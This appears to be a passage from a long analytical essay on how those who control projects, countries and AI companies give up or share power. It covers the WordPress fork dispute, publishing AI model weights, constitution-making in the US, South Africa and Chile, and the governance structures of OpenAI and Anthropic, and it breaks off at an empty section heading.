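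The right to fork did little to help WP Engine in those months. The company already had the code, but its customers depended on a server that Mullenweg owned. In January 2025, he closed the WordPress.org accounts of several people who had criticised how he ran the project, and invited them to start a fork. Some of them instead helped to launch FAIR, a Linux Foundation project that distributes updates and add-ons without WordPress.org, in effect choosing to copy the servers rather than the software.

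The dispute has since reached Automattic's board, which forced Mullenweg to take leave in September 2026, according to Hale (2026) in *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg 'forced' into leave of absence*. The attempt to oust him failed after 33 hours, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg*. Even if it had succeeded, dismissing him from Automattic would not by itself have transferred his personal ownership of WordPress.org.

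Two years after Mullenweg cut off WP Engine, the best check on him is still a court, where the lawsuit continues. That same month, a judge allowed WP Engine's antitrust claims to proceed but ruled for Automattic on seven points (Montti, 2026, *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*). WP Engine also asked for penalties over Mullenweg's use of disappearing messages. *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026) reports that the judge had not seen enough to find that anyone had destroyed evidence.

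### Publishing an AI model's weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and suitable computers can run and adapt the model. A company that publishes the weights cannot take them back. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but someone leaked them online within about a week, and Meta could not recall the copies.

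Publishing a model's weights, though, hands over less power than it appears to. Nobody can yet read weights the way programmers read a project's code and improve it line by line. Without the training data and methods, a recipient cannot rebuild the model or easily find out why it behaves as it does. Running a large model for many users also takes a lot of computing power, which the recipient may have to rent from one of the companies it hoped to stop depending on.

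The greatest difficulty in forking a leading AI model is training its successors. In the formula for the cost of a fork, r is what users must spend each year to keep up with the original. For a tool like Terraform, that means paying some developers, but for an AI model it means paying for this training. If that raises r from $3 million to $1 billion a year, the controller can impose costs of more than $1 billion a year on users before a fork saves them money. Published weights still give customers an alternative if the company raises its prices or cuts them off, but that alternative loses value as newer models overtake it.

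Publishing one model also does not commit a company to publishing the next. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in July 2024 that open-source AI was the way forward. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. People who already had Meta's models kept them, but they could not make the company publish later ones.

Publishing a model's weights also removes any chance of a joint check on misuse. Suppose ten governments agree that a powerful model may perform certain dangerous tasks only if seven of them approve. Once the weights are public, each government can use its own copy without asking the others, and so can anyone else with enough computing power. A company's safety training is a weak substitute for that check. In 2023, Gade and colleagues removed it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

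Letting anyone take a copy is less risky with most open-source software, because a bad fork mainly harms the people who choose to use it, whereas an AI model that can help someone build a weapon endangers people who never had a say. A controller could instead give copies to a few recipients under strict security, so that they could carry on without the controller while everyone else was kept from having the model. But any recipient could misuse its copy, and each additional one makes a leak of the weights more likely.

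## Constitutional conventions and guarantees for those who step down

People who dislike how someone runs an open-source project can copy it and leave. The citizens of a country have to share one government, so changing who rules requires new rules for everyone. The controller usually convenes the body that writes them, because nobody else has the authority. If the controller dominates that body, few people will believe it is really giving up power, but otherwise the body may ignore its wishes.

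Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) distinguishes between upstream and downstream limits on a constitutional assembly. Upstream limits come from those who convene the assembly or choose its members, who may tell it what to discuss or how to vote. Downstream limits come from those who must ratify the finished text, since drafters have to avoid anything the ratifiers would refuse. The same people often impose both, because conveners like to keep final approval for themselves.

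### Philadelphia and other disobedient assemblies

In 1787, the Continental Congress, the weak central body of the United States, called a convention in Philadelphia to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. Elster lists three ways in which the delegates ignored their instructions: they wrote an entirely new constitution, asked special state conventions instead of the state legislatures to ratify it, and required only nine states to approve it, although the Articles required all thirteen.

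The delegates bypassed their most likely opponents by changing the ratification rules. The state legislatures stood to lose power under the new constitution, and Rhode Island, which had refused to send delegates, could have blocked it alone under the old rules. If each of thirteen states had a 0.9 probability of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all thirteen would agree is about 25%, while the chance that at least nine would agree is over 99%. Congress sent the text to the states without endorsing it, and the ninth state ratified it in June 1788. Rhode Island held out until 1790, more than a year after the new government began work.

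Some instructions did constrain the convention. Delaware's legislature had told its delegates to insist on equal votes for every state, and the small states won equality in the Senate. Those states could threaten to walk out or refuse to ratify, whereas Congress had few threats it could make.

Louis XVI of France called the Estates General in 1789 to raise revenue. Many delegates arrived with orders from their constituents to give the king an absolute veto in the new constitution, but the assembly set those orders aside. The king moved troops close to Versailles, where the assembly was meeting, but withdrew them after a Paris crowd stormed the Bastille. Even the Allied powers occupying West Germany got only part of what they wanted from the drafters of its 1949 constitution. The Germans resisted some of the decentralisation the Allies had asked for, and avoided a referendum by arguing that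 it would help Communist propaganda.

Elster argues that an assembly meets because the old regime has failed, so its members see little reason to obey that regime. He draws on only a few assemblies, all in Europe and North America, but in each, the conveners' instructions held only where someone with independent power was ready to reject a text that violated them.

### How South Africans agreed on an unwritten text

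In February 1990, South Africa's white minority government announced that it would negotiate with the African National Congress (ANC) and the other movements fighting apartheid. The talks almost collapsed over who would write the new constitution, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996). The government was willing to give up power to the majority but wanted to help design the system that followed. The liberation movements replied that only elected representatives could write a constitution, but no election had ever been open to the whole country.

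In November 1993, the two sides agreed on a transition in stages:

1. The negotiators wrote an interim constitution, which took full effect on 27 April 1994. It included 34 principles that the final constitution had to follow.
2. All adults could vote for a new parliament, whose two houses sat together as a Constitutional Assembly.
3. The assembly had two years to pass a final text by a two-thirds majority.
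4. A new Constitutional Court had to certify that every provision complied with the principles. Until it did, the text had no legal force.

The principles required, among other things, a bill of rights that courts could enforce, an independent judiciary and special majorities for constitutional amendments. They left most of the detail to the assembly. Each side could accept a text it had not seen, because the principles ruled out the outcomes it feared most.

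A simple example shows why the court was needed as well. Suppose the outgoing government scores possible constitutions from 0 to 6 and could get 4 by clinging to power. If an assembly without limits is equally likely to produce any score in that range, its text is worth 3 on average, and the government refuses to step down. Principles that exclude everything below 4 raise the average to 5. But if the court enforces them only with probability q, the deal is worth

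5q + 3(1 − q)

which reaches 4 only if q is at least one half. The government had to think the court more likely than not to do its job.

The two-thirds rule protected the minority less than it seemed to. The ANC won about 63% of the vote in 1994, so it needed votes from other parties to pass a text. But if the assembly deadlocked, a simple majority could send a draft to a referendum, where it needed 60% of the vote to pass. The ANC had a fair chance of winning that alone, but the court would have had to certify the draft first.

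The Heritage Portal notes how strange it was that unelected judges had to test the work of an elected assembly against principles written by unelected negotiators. Yet the liberation movements got what they had insisted on, because elected representatives wrote the constitution and chose freely within those principles.

### The court's refusal

The assembly passed its text on 8 May 1996 with the support of about 86% of its members. Five political parties and 84 other objectors then challenged it before the court. The judges dismissed most of the objections, including several about abortion, because the principles left those matters to the assembly. But on 6 September they refused to certify the text.

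The judges found that the draft constitution was too easy to amend and did not properly entrench the bill of rights. It also failed to secure the independence of the commission that oversaw the civil service, and it did not set out in enough detail how local government would work. The hardest question was whether the provinces had lost too much power. The principles forbade giving them powers "substantially less than or substantially inferior to" those in the interim constitution. The judges compared the two documents power by power and decided that the losses, in areas such as policing and education, were not substantial by themselves but became substantial when combined with new rules that helped national laws prevail over provincial ones. They admitted that this assessment was partly subjective.

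Elster had predicted that a parliament that writes a constitution will give itself wide powers to amend it, so he recommended that a separate assembly write it. South Africa's parliament did give itself such powers. The amendment rules were especially important because once the court certified a text, nobody could challenge it under the principles again. From then on, those rules would be the minority's main protection.

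The assembly passed a revised text on 11 October, and the court approved it on 4 December in *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996). Changing the bill of rights now required two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces. The provinces were still weaker than under the interim constitution, but the judges no longer considered the difference substantial.

President Nelson Mandela, the ANC's leader, had appointed these judges, so their refusal is good evidence of their independence. It is weaker evidence that a court can restrain a determined majority, because the judges thought the defects would be easy to fix and the ANC lost little by fixing them.

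Days before South Africa's 1994 election, the Inkatha Freedom Party, which wanted strong provinces, agreed to take part in return for a promise of international mediation of its demands. The mediation never happened, and Inkatha walked out of the Constitutional Assembly the next year. The larger parties could let the promise lapse because no court could enforce it and the final text did not depend on the mediation.

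### Temporary guarantees

People who give up power often fear for their jobs, their property and their freedom. The recipients can promise to protect them and then break the promise. Argentina's generals granted themselves an amnesty in 1983, and the newly elected Congress annulled it within months. Elster describes a similar case in Czechoslovakia. Czech members of the federal parliament were expected to vote to dissolve the federation, which would end their own jobs, in return for seats in a new Czech Senate. After the split, the Czech deputies who had made the offer kept these rivals out, and three years later they still had not scheduled Senate elections.

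South Africa wrote its main guarantees into the interim constitution. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a share of the cabinet posts, and a party with 80 could name a deputy president. F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, became a deputy president this way. The constitutional principles extended this power-sharing until 30 April 1999. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018) also describes a "sunset clause" that protected soldiers, police and civil servants, most of them white, from being replaced. These people ran the ministries and the army, so they could have wrecked the handover.

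A temporary guarantee burdens those who receive power less than a permanent one, but people close to retirement may value it almost as much. If d is again the weight on next year's gains, a benefit lasting n years is worth a fraction 1 − dⁿ of a permanent one. With d at 0.9, a five-year guarantee is worth 41% of a permanent one. For an official who cares less about the distant future, with d at 0.7, it is worth 83%.

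Albertus and Menaldo argue that the outgoing National Party "basically had veto power" over the country's institutions. That seems too strong. The ANC held most of the cabinet posts, and the National Party left the government in June 1996, almost three years early, complaining that it had too little influence. The final constitution did not require power-sharing after 1999.

Albertus and Menaldo also link the negotiated transition to South Africa's continuing inequality, noting that black South Africans earn on average one-sixth of what white South Africans earn. Lasting protections for property may have slowed redistribution. But the temporary guarantees are a poor explanation for inequality decades after they expired, especially as the ANC has led every government since 1994.

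### Chile's appointed senators

General Augusto Pinochet seized power in Chile in 1973 and put a new constitution to a vote in 1980, under his dictatorship. It required voters to accept or reject the military's candidate for another eight years before Pinochet's term ended in 1989. Pinochet was the candidate, and in October 1988 he lost by 56% to 44%. The government and the opposition then negotiated some changes to the constitution, which voters approved, and an elected president, Patricio Aylwin, took office under the amended constitution in March 1990.

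The constitution still gave the old regime a great deal of protection:

- Nine senators held office by appointment. Four of them were the choice of a National Security Council on which the military commanders sat.
- The president could not freely dismiss the commanders. Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998 and then became a senator for life.
- Each district elected two members of Congress, and the leading list won both seats only if it got twice as many votes as the runner-up. In a two-way race, a list with just over a third of the vote won as many seats as its opponent.

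A separate law gave the armed forces a tenth of the state copper company's export revenue, so Congress could not easily cut their budget.

Aylwin's coalition won 22 of the 38 elected seats in the Senate. With the nine appointed senators, its opponents had 25 votes out of 47. The coalition had won the election but could not pass an ordinary law through the Senate without help from opposing senators.

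Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why such arrangements last. Changing them takes large majorities, and opponents of the old rules may disagree about what should replace them. A new government that ignores one part of the constitution also weakens its own claim to be obeyed. The old elite and the army can use the text as a shared standard for deciding when to act together, as opponents of later English kings could with Parliament's written list of offences. In May 1993, soldiers in combat dress gathered near Chile's presidential palace during a dispute over an inquiry into army payments to Pinochet's son. Nobody could be sure that the army would stay in its barracks if the government pushed harder.

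South Africa's main guarantees protected particular people for a fixed time while the majority governed. Chile's had no end date and gave the losing side a say over laws unrelated to its own safety. A guarantee becomes retained power when its holders can use it to decide other people's affairs. It is hardest to remove when they can also use it to block its repeal, as in Chile, where appointed senators could vote on whether to abolish appointed seats.

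Myanmar's generals kept even more power through their 2008 constitution, which reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the military and required more than three-quarters of its members to approve important amendments. Fearon and Francois explain in *Elite-Initiated Democratization* that the elected party could pass laws but could not carry them out in areas that the military controlled. In February 2021, the army took back the rest in a coup. Its large share of power had not kept it loyal to the arrangement, and its control of the soldiers and police had made the coup easier.

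Chile eventually removed its guarantees. In 2005, Congress abolished the appointed and lifetime senators and let the president dismiss military commanders. By then, centre-left presidents had helped to choose some of the appointed senators, so the right had less reason to defend them. Congress replaced the electoral system ten years later. The officers might have accepted weaker guarantees in 1990, but the opposition could not safely find out by offering less.

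### Two rejected constitutions

After mass protests in 2019, Chile's parties agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the 1980 constitution. In October 2020, 78% voted to do so. They then elected a convention of 155 members, which needed a two-thirds majority to approve each article. The main right-wing list won 37 seats, too few to block an article. In September 2022, voters rejected the convention's draft by 62% to 38%.

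Chile's second attempt at a new constitution looked more like South Africa's. The parties in Congress fixed twelve principles in advance, experts wrote a first draft, and a panel of lawyers could rule on whether the text broke the principles. But the right won more than the three-fifths of elected seats needed to approve a text, so one side could again write the constitution without its opponents. In December 2023, voters rejected that draft too, by 56% to 44%.

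For both of Chile's drafts, one side had enough seats to ignore the other while drafting, but it still needed a majority in a referendum. Fewer than half of eligible voters voted in the election for the first convention. Voting in the 2022 referendum was compulsory and turnout was about 86%, so the electorate that judged the first draft was very different from the one that had chosen its drafters. South Africa never put its final text to a referendum, so nobody knows whether voters would have approved it. Chile's drafts also contained many unpopular proposals, so the procedure alone cannot explain why they failed.

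Wider evidence suggests that leaving out the other side does harm even when a constitution passes. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) examines constitutions adopted or implemented under democracy between 1900 and 2015, using a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in countries that did something with changes in those that did not. Constitutions based on inclusive agreements among political elites improved liberal democracy. The gain was expected to be largest in the early years, while the balance of power among the groups that made the agreement was still roughly the same.

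When an attempt to replace the rules fails, the old ones stay in force, as Intelsat's interim terms would have if its talks had collapsed. Chile therefore still has its 1980 constitution, although few of Pinochet's original guarantees remain in it.

### How often new democracies inherit old rules

Albertus and Menaldo studied 122 transitions to democracy since 1800 and found that in 80 of them (66%), the new democracy inherited a constitution made under a dictatorship. Only 26 of those 80 democracies later annulled it. Albertus and Menaldo conclude that outgoing elites commonly design democracy to protect themselves, and that this helps explain why democracies do not, on average, redistribute more than dictatorships.

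Albertus and Menaldo (2014) summarise the long-standing sceptical view that pacts and constitutions cannot protect a former dictator, because nobody can enforce them after the handover. If that were always true, new democracies would discard inherited constitutions much more often than they do.

The 66% figure nevertheless overstates how often rulers plan their own exits. A constitution counts as inherited even if nobody wrote it with a handover in mind. Mexico's 2000 transition is included, for example, although its constitution dates from 1917. Nine of the 26 annulled constitutions, including Spain's and Bulgaria's, were gone by the year after the transition, so they could have protected the old elite only briefly. The count also depends on which changes of government qualify as democratic transitions. Fearon and Francois combine Albertus and Menaldo's data on constitutions with a different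 list of transitions, from 1946 to 2004, and get 37 out of 77, or 48%.

South Africa, the book's opening example, is missing from the 122, probably because Albertus and Menaldo count a country as democratic only once power has passed from one party to another. That had not happened in South Africa by the end of their data.

### Mistakes and confident concessions

Many theories of democratisation, including Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the franchise, assume that rulers choose to give up power. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) tested that assumption on 270 episodes between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions of democratisation. Treisman summarised each episode from historical sources, then judged on a five-point scale how well the evidence fitted each theory and whether the ruler had made a serious mistake. A mistake meant passing up a feasible course that offered a better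 chance of keeping power.

Averaged across the definitions, rulers probably or very probably brought about democracy by mistake in 74% of cases. They chose it deliberately in 23%, and in the remaining 3% they lost power without making any clear mistake. Pinochet, one of Treisman's main examples, was so sure of winning in 1988 that his team tried to make fraud impossible. When he lost, other members of the junta refused to declare a state of emergency for him.

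Mistakes are easy to see in hindsight, particularly when a ruler has fallen. Treisman tried to guard against this by marking doubtful cases as unclear and having an assistant recode 14 episodes from the same sources. The assistant agreed on all 12 that Treisman had attributed to mistakes. But the study covers only rulers who lost power or shared it. Dictators who survive make mistakes too, so the figures cannot show how much a mistake raises the chance of democracy.

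Slater and Wong (2012), in *Conceding and Thriving*, describe rulers who gave up dictatorship because they expected to win elections. Their longer article, *The Strength to Concede* (2013), explains that ruling parties exist to rule, which they can also do in a democracy. Slater and Wong argue that a party is most likely to risk democratizing in a "bittersweet spot," when it is still much stronger than its rivals but has had a clear warning of decline, such as a poor election result or an economic crisis. Its leaders must also decide to act on the warning. The United States was in a similar position when it bargained over Intelsat.

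Their main examples of rulers conceding from strength are Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia. Taiwan fits best, since its ruling party allowed free elections and held the presidency until 2000. In South Korea, the ruling party's candidate won in 1987 with only 37% of the vote because the opposition split. Indonesia's Golkar party came second in 1999 with 22%, although it then joined one coalition government after another. The three cases show that rulers can concede from strength, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

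The three accounts even disagree about South Africa:

| Work | Evidence | Why rulers give up power | What happened in South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertus and Menaldo | 122 transitions since 1800 | They can protect themselves with rules written in advance | The outgoing government largely controlled the transition and protected its supporters |
| Treisman | 270 episodes, 1800–2015 | Most do not mean to, and lose control through mistakes | An elite that may have feared revolution agreed to redistribution |
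| Slater and Wong | Three main cases in Asia | They expect to keep winning under democracy | The National Party waited too long and became obsolete |

Treisman's account best explains why the government negotiated, and Slater and Wong's best explains why its party did so badly afterwards. The National Party won 20% of the vote in 1994 and dissolved in 2005. It did obtain real protection for its supporters, as Albertus and Menaldo argue, but a party that controlled the transition would probably have kept more for itself.

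Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate the decision to leave from the bargaining over terms. Pinochet lost the plebiscite through miscalculation, then spent his last months in office negotiating protections for the military. Treisman finds the same sequence, a blunder followed by a deliberate bargain, in about 19% of all cases. Recipients may therefore have to negotiate guarantees at short notice with a controller who never planned to leave and still commands the army.

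## OpenAI and the nonprofit that appoints its board

South Africa's negotiators settled in writing who would receive power, by what date, and which court would check the result. OpenAI has made much vaguer promises. Since 2015 it has pledged that AI will benefit everyone, and its CEO, Sam Altman, has suggested more than once that the world's people should help govern it.

### Promises from 2015 to 2023

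Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion from donors. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that it aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders" and that AI should be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. It would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI was offering to share the technology, but not the decisions about it. But within weeks Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk in an email that OpenAI later published that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

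OpenAI declared in its 2018 Charter that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also described something close to a trigger: it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety, and came near to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical case might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the project shared its values and how close it was, so no outsider could establish that the conditions had been met.

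Altman went further in interviews. In 2016 he told the New Yorker that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, according to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*. In 2023 he imagined governments and trusted international institutions writing a document that AI developers would have to follow. That June he told a Bloomberg conference that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him, and that the board should be democratised to all of humanity over time.

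In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI, but said the results would not be binding for the time being. In 2025, the company asked about a thousand people how its models should behave and changed some of its written rules in response. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, both exercises would count only as advice (level 1). The nonprofit's directors still choose their own successors, so OpenAI does not have the elected board that Altman described in 2016.

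### The nonprofit's legal powers

Donations soon proved too small for OpenAI's plans. In 2019 the directors moved the staff and the business into a new for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that the nonprofit kept control because its directors ran the subsidiary. They apparently owed no duty to investors, only to the mission of building AGI that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation."

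The subsidiary also capped profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get back no more than $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. This gave the public what Meng and colleagues call a pure spoils transfer, meaning money without power.

By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the subsidiary, but it had no seat on the board. The board's six directors had full legal control of one of the world's most valuable start-ups.

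### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They were Sutskever, the researcher Helen Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details. Greg Brockman, the chairman, resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

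Investors and senior managers pressed for Altman's return. One manager told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, and a director replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission." On 19 November the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever signed it, as did Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier. By 22 November the board had given way. Altman returned to his job, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to remain a director.

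The board had all the formal control in this dispute and very little of the effective control:

| Party | Legal say over who ran OpenAI | What it could do in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Could appoint and dismiss the chief executive and directors | Could not replace the staff or the computers |
| Staff | None | Could leave together |
| Microsoft | None | Could hire the staff and give them computers to continue their work |
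| Other investors | None | Could withhold money, including from a planned purchase of employees' shares |

Neither the staff nor Microsoft could have won alone. Without Microsoft's offer, 700 people would have had to find new employers or raise billions of dollars, and many would probably have waited to see what their colleagues did. The offer made leaving easy, and everyone could see from the letter how many others were ready to go. Leaving would have worked much like a fork with a rich sponsor, except that the people who left would have carried the knowledge in their heads. If the board had held out, it would have kept legal control of a nearly empty company, while the research that worried some directors continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say.

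*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that companies with a social mission usually try to protect it from shareholders, but that at OpenAI the pressure came from "superstakeholders", such as employees and suppliers who also own a share of future profits. OpenAI's staff were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, so many had a large sum at stake. Some also admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, and it is impossible to tell from the letter which of these motives drove them.

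The directors may also have lost through poor preparation. They had not found a successor who would stand by them, and they did not give the staff a clear breach to judge. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, offered his own explanation in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, blaming "misplaced concern about existential risk". A board with a better-documented case might have kept enough of the staff to survive, but it would still have had to persuade them because it could not make them stay.

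### The bargain of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control by turning the subsidiary into an ordinary-looking company in which the nonprofit would be a large shareholder. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on ending the profit cap. The change needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

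The final terms came out on 28 October 2025 and removed the profit cap. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. The Foundation received 26% of the shares and the right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%.

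The Foundation holds a 26% stake in the company, but its control comes from a special class of share that lets it appoint and remove all the directors. It would still choose the whole board if new investors cut its stake to 10%, whereas Comsat's votes in Intelsat shrank as other members joined. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any year by a two-thirds vote among themselves. If votes follow shareholdings, Microsoft started with 36% of that vote, enough to block a removal on its own. The Foundation can also choose who fills any empty seat.

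The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not profit, on safety and security issues. A memorandum with California's attorney general and a matching statement from Delaware's preserve the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

### The same people on both boards

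According to Fried and Reiter's summary of their paper, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. He chairs the safety committee, and the attorneys general require its chair, but not its other members, to stay off the company's board.

A director who sits on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, and who votes at the Foundation to halt a profitable release, must then answer for the lost income at the company. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, considers the 2025 terms stronger than the earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She added that outsiders can hardly tell how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

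In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so at least two Foundation directors are now somewhat independent of the business. Altman is still a director, but so is D'Angelo, who helped to dismiss him. Gioino (2026) therefore oversimplifies in writing, in *Harvard Law: Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman himself selected the board.

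Management still ordinarily decides whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker reports that an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, so the committee is in much the same position as the critics of ICANN's board.

### Guardians who do too much

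Critics usually expect directors like these to do too little, because everyone around them gains from growth. Fried and Reiter call such directors self-appointed guardians, because they can override investors but answer to nobody. They argue that guardians may also do too much, harming both their investors and their own mission.

Their precedent is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice-cream maker known for progressive politics. The consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to reserve nine of the eleven board seats for independent directors who would choose their own successors. The board looked after the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

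Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their quarrels private for two decades. In July 2021, the board decided to end sales in the Palestinian territories that Israel occupies, and Ben & Jerry's told its Israeli licensee that it would not renew his licence. At least six American states moved to sell their Unilever holdings, and the licensee sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, so the board's decision ended up securing the sales it was meant to stop.

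Fried and Reiter see the same "double trouble" at OpenAI. The board nearly destroyed the investors' stake, Altman stayed, and safety-minded researchers such as Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies. The comparison is strongest on the risk to investors and weaker on the mission, because people disagree about why the board acted. An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, led to Altman's dismissal. Fried and Reiter answer that the damage was the same whatever the motive.

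Two cases are also very few, and the Ben & Jerry's case can be interpreted in more than one way. Unilever released poor financial results in the same month as the boycott announcement, so either could have contributed to the fall in its share price. The directors say they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont in 2008, which would count as a success. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes.

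The ending also suggests that these guardians had too little power to enforce their decisions. Unilever had promised them a say over the brand, but it could still sell the Israeli business without their consent. In late 2025 it spun off its ice-cream brands, and the new parent company imposed term limits that forced out the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court. If they are right about their contract, the controller broke its commitment to share power once keeping it went against the controller's interests.

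OpenAI's guardians have firmer legal powers than that. But Fried and Reiter doubt that the present directors will repeat what the board did in 2023, because rivals have caught up and engineers could again take an abandoned project elsewhere. They worry more about future directors, whom nobody can yet foresee. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting a large enough majority of its investors override its guardians, which makes the guardians somewhat less independent.

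### Who can hold the Foundation to its terms

The obvious reply to Fried and Reiter is that OpenAI's directors now answer to two attorneys general. The attorneys general can apparently intervene if the Foundation appoints or fails to remove directors who act against the mission, or if the safety committee neglects its work. They have already shown some strength, since OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control after talking to them. California's attorney general also did more than ICANN's own community to stop the sale of .org.

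But in 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general's consent to restructure, so they could get what they wanted by withholding it. Now they would have to discover a breach and sue a company with far more money and lawyers. Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, the means or the political clout to do so. Fried also told Gioino in June 2026 that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

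Few others can enforce the mission. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation owe no duty to the public it is meant to benefit. While the company is unlisted, only shareholders who own at least 2% of it can sue over how directors balance their obligations. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion in October 2025, so a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion.

Musk, who had left the board in 2018, turned to the courts in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken OpenAI's founding agreement. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them, but on 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk. He runs a competing AI company, so he was not well placed to represent the public. Still, if a co-founder as rich as Musk could not enforce the early promises, an ordinary ChatGPT user has little hope of doing so.

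### Does the structure change what the company does?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) looks at conduct rather than legal powers. The study, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity, but Google's parent is a conventional company, while OpenAI and Anthropic adopted special structures to protect that aim. If the structures worked, those two should have behaved noticeably better than Google.

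Lévesque concludes that all three companies ultimately resolve any conflict in favour of financial interests, largely because training and running AI systems requires so much capital. But three companies are too few to separate the effect of a legal structure from that of competition or of the people in charge. OpenAI's board also did put something ahead of profit in November 2023, though only for five days. That episode supports the narrower conclusion that a legal structure fails to constrain a company when its investors and employees refuse to accept the board's decisions.

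Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the study, predicts that selling shares on the stock market will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first. A listing would also give outsiders new tools, because listed companies have to disclose more under securities law and campaigners can buy shares and press for change. These tools work best for people who can afford shares, and the Foundation would still appoint the board.

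### A small board choosing its successors

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's Foundation had eight directors, including Altman. The board chooses its own new members, and nobody outside it can nominate a director or vote one out.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the only elected officials with a formal role in the arrangement. Voters choose them for many reasons unrelated to OpenAI, and most of the people OpenAI has promised to benefit live in other places. So although the restructuring kept investors from controlling the company, it did not give the public control.

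The Foundation could begin to share that control without asking investors, because it appoints every director of the company. It could, for example, fill some seats with people an outside assembly chooses. But it could stop a year later, unless it first put the arrangement into rules it could not change alone.

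## Anthropic's founder share and its trust

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a timetable to its corporate charter for handing control of its board to a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust now has the right to elect four of the company's seven directors. But when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders received a special share that carries a majority of the votes on most other matters. By one reading of the company's filing, the founders can also overrule the Trust if the company's employees agree.

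### How the Trust works

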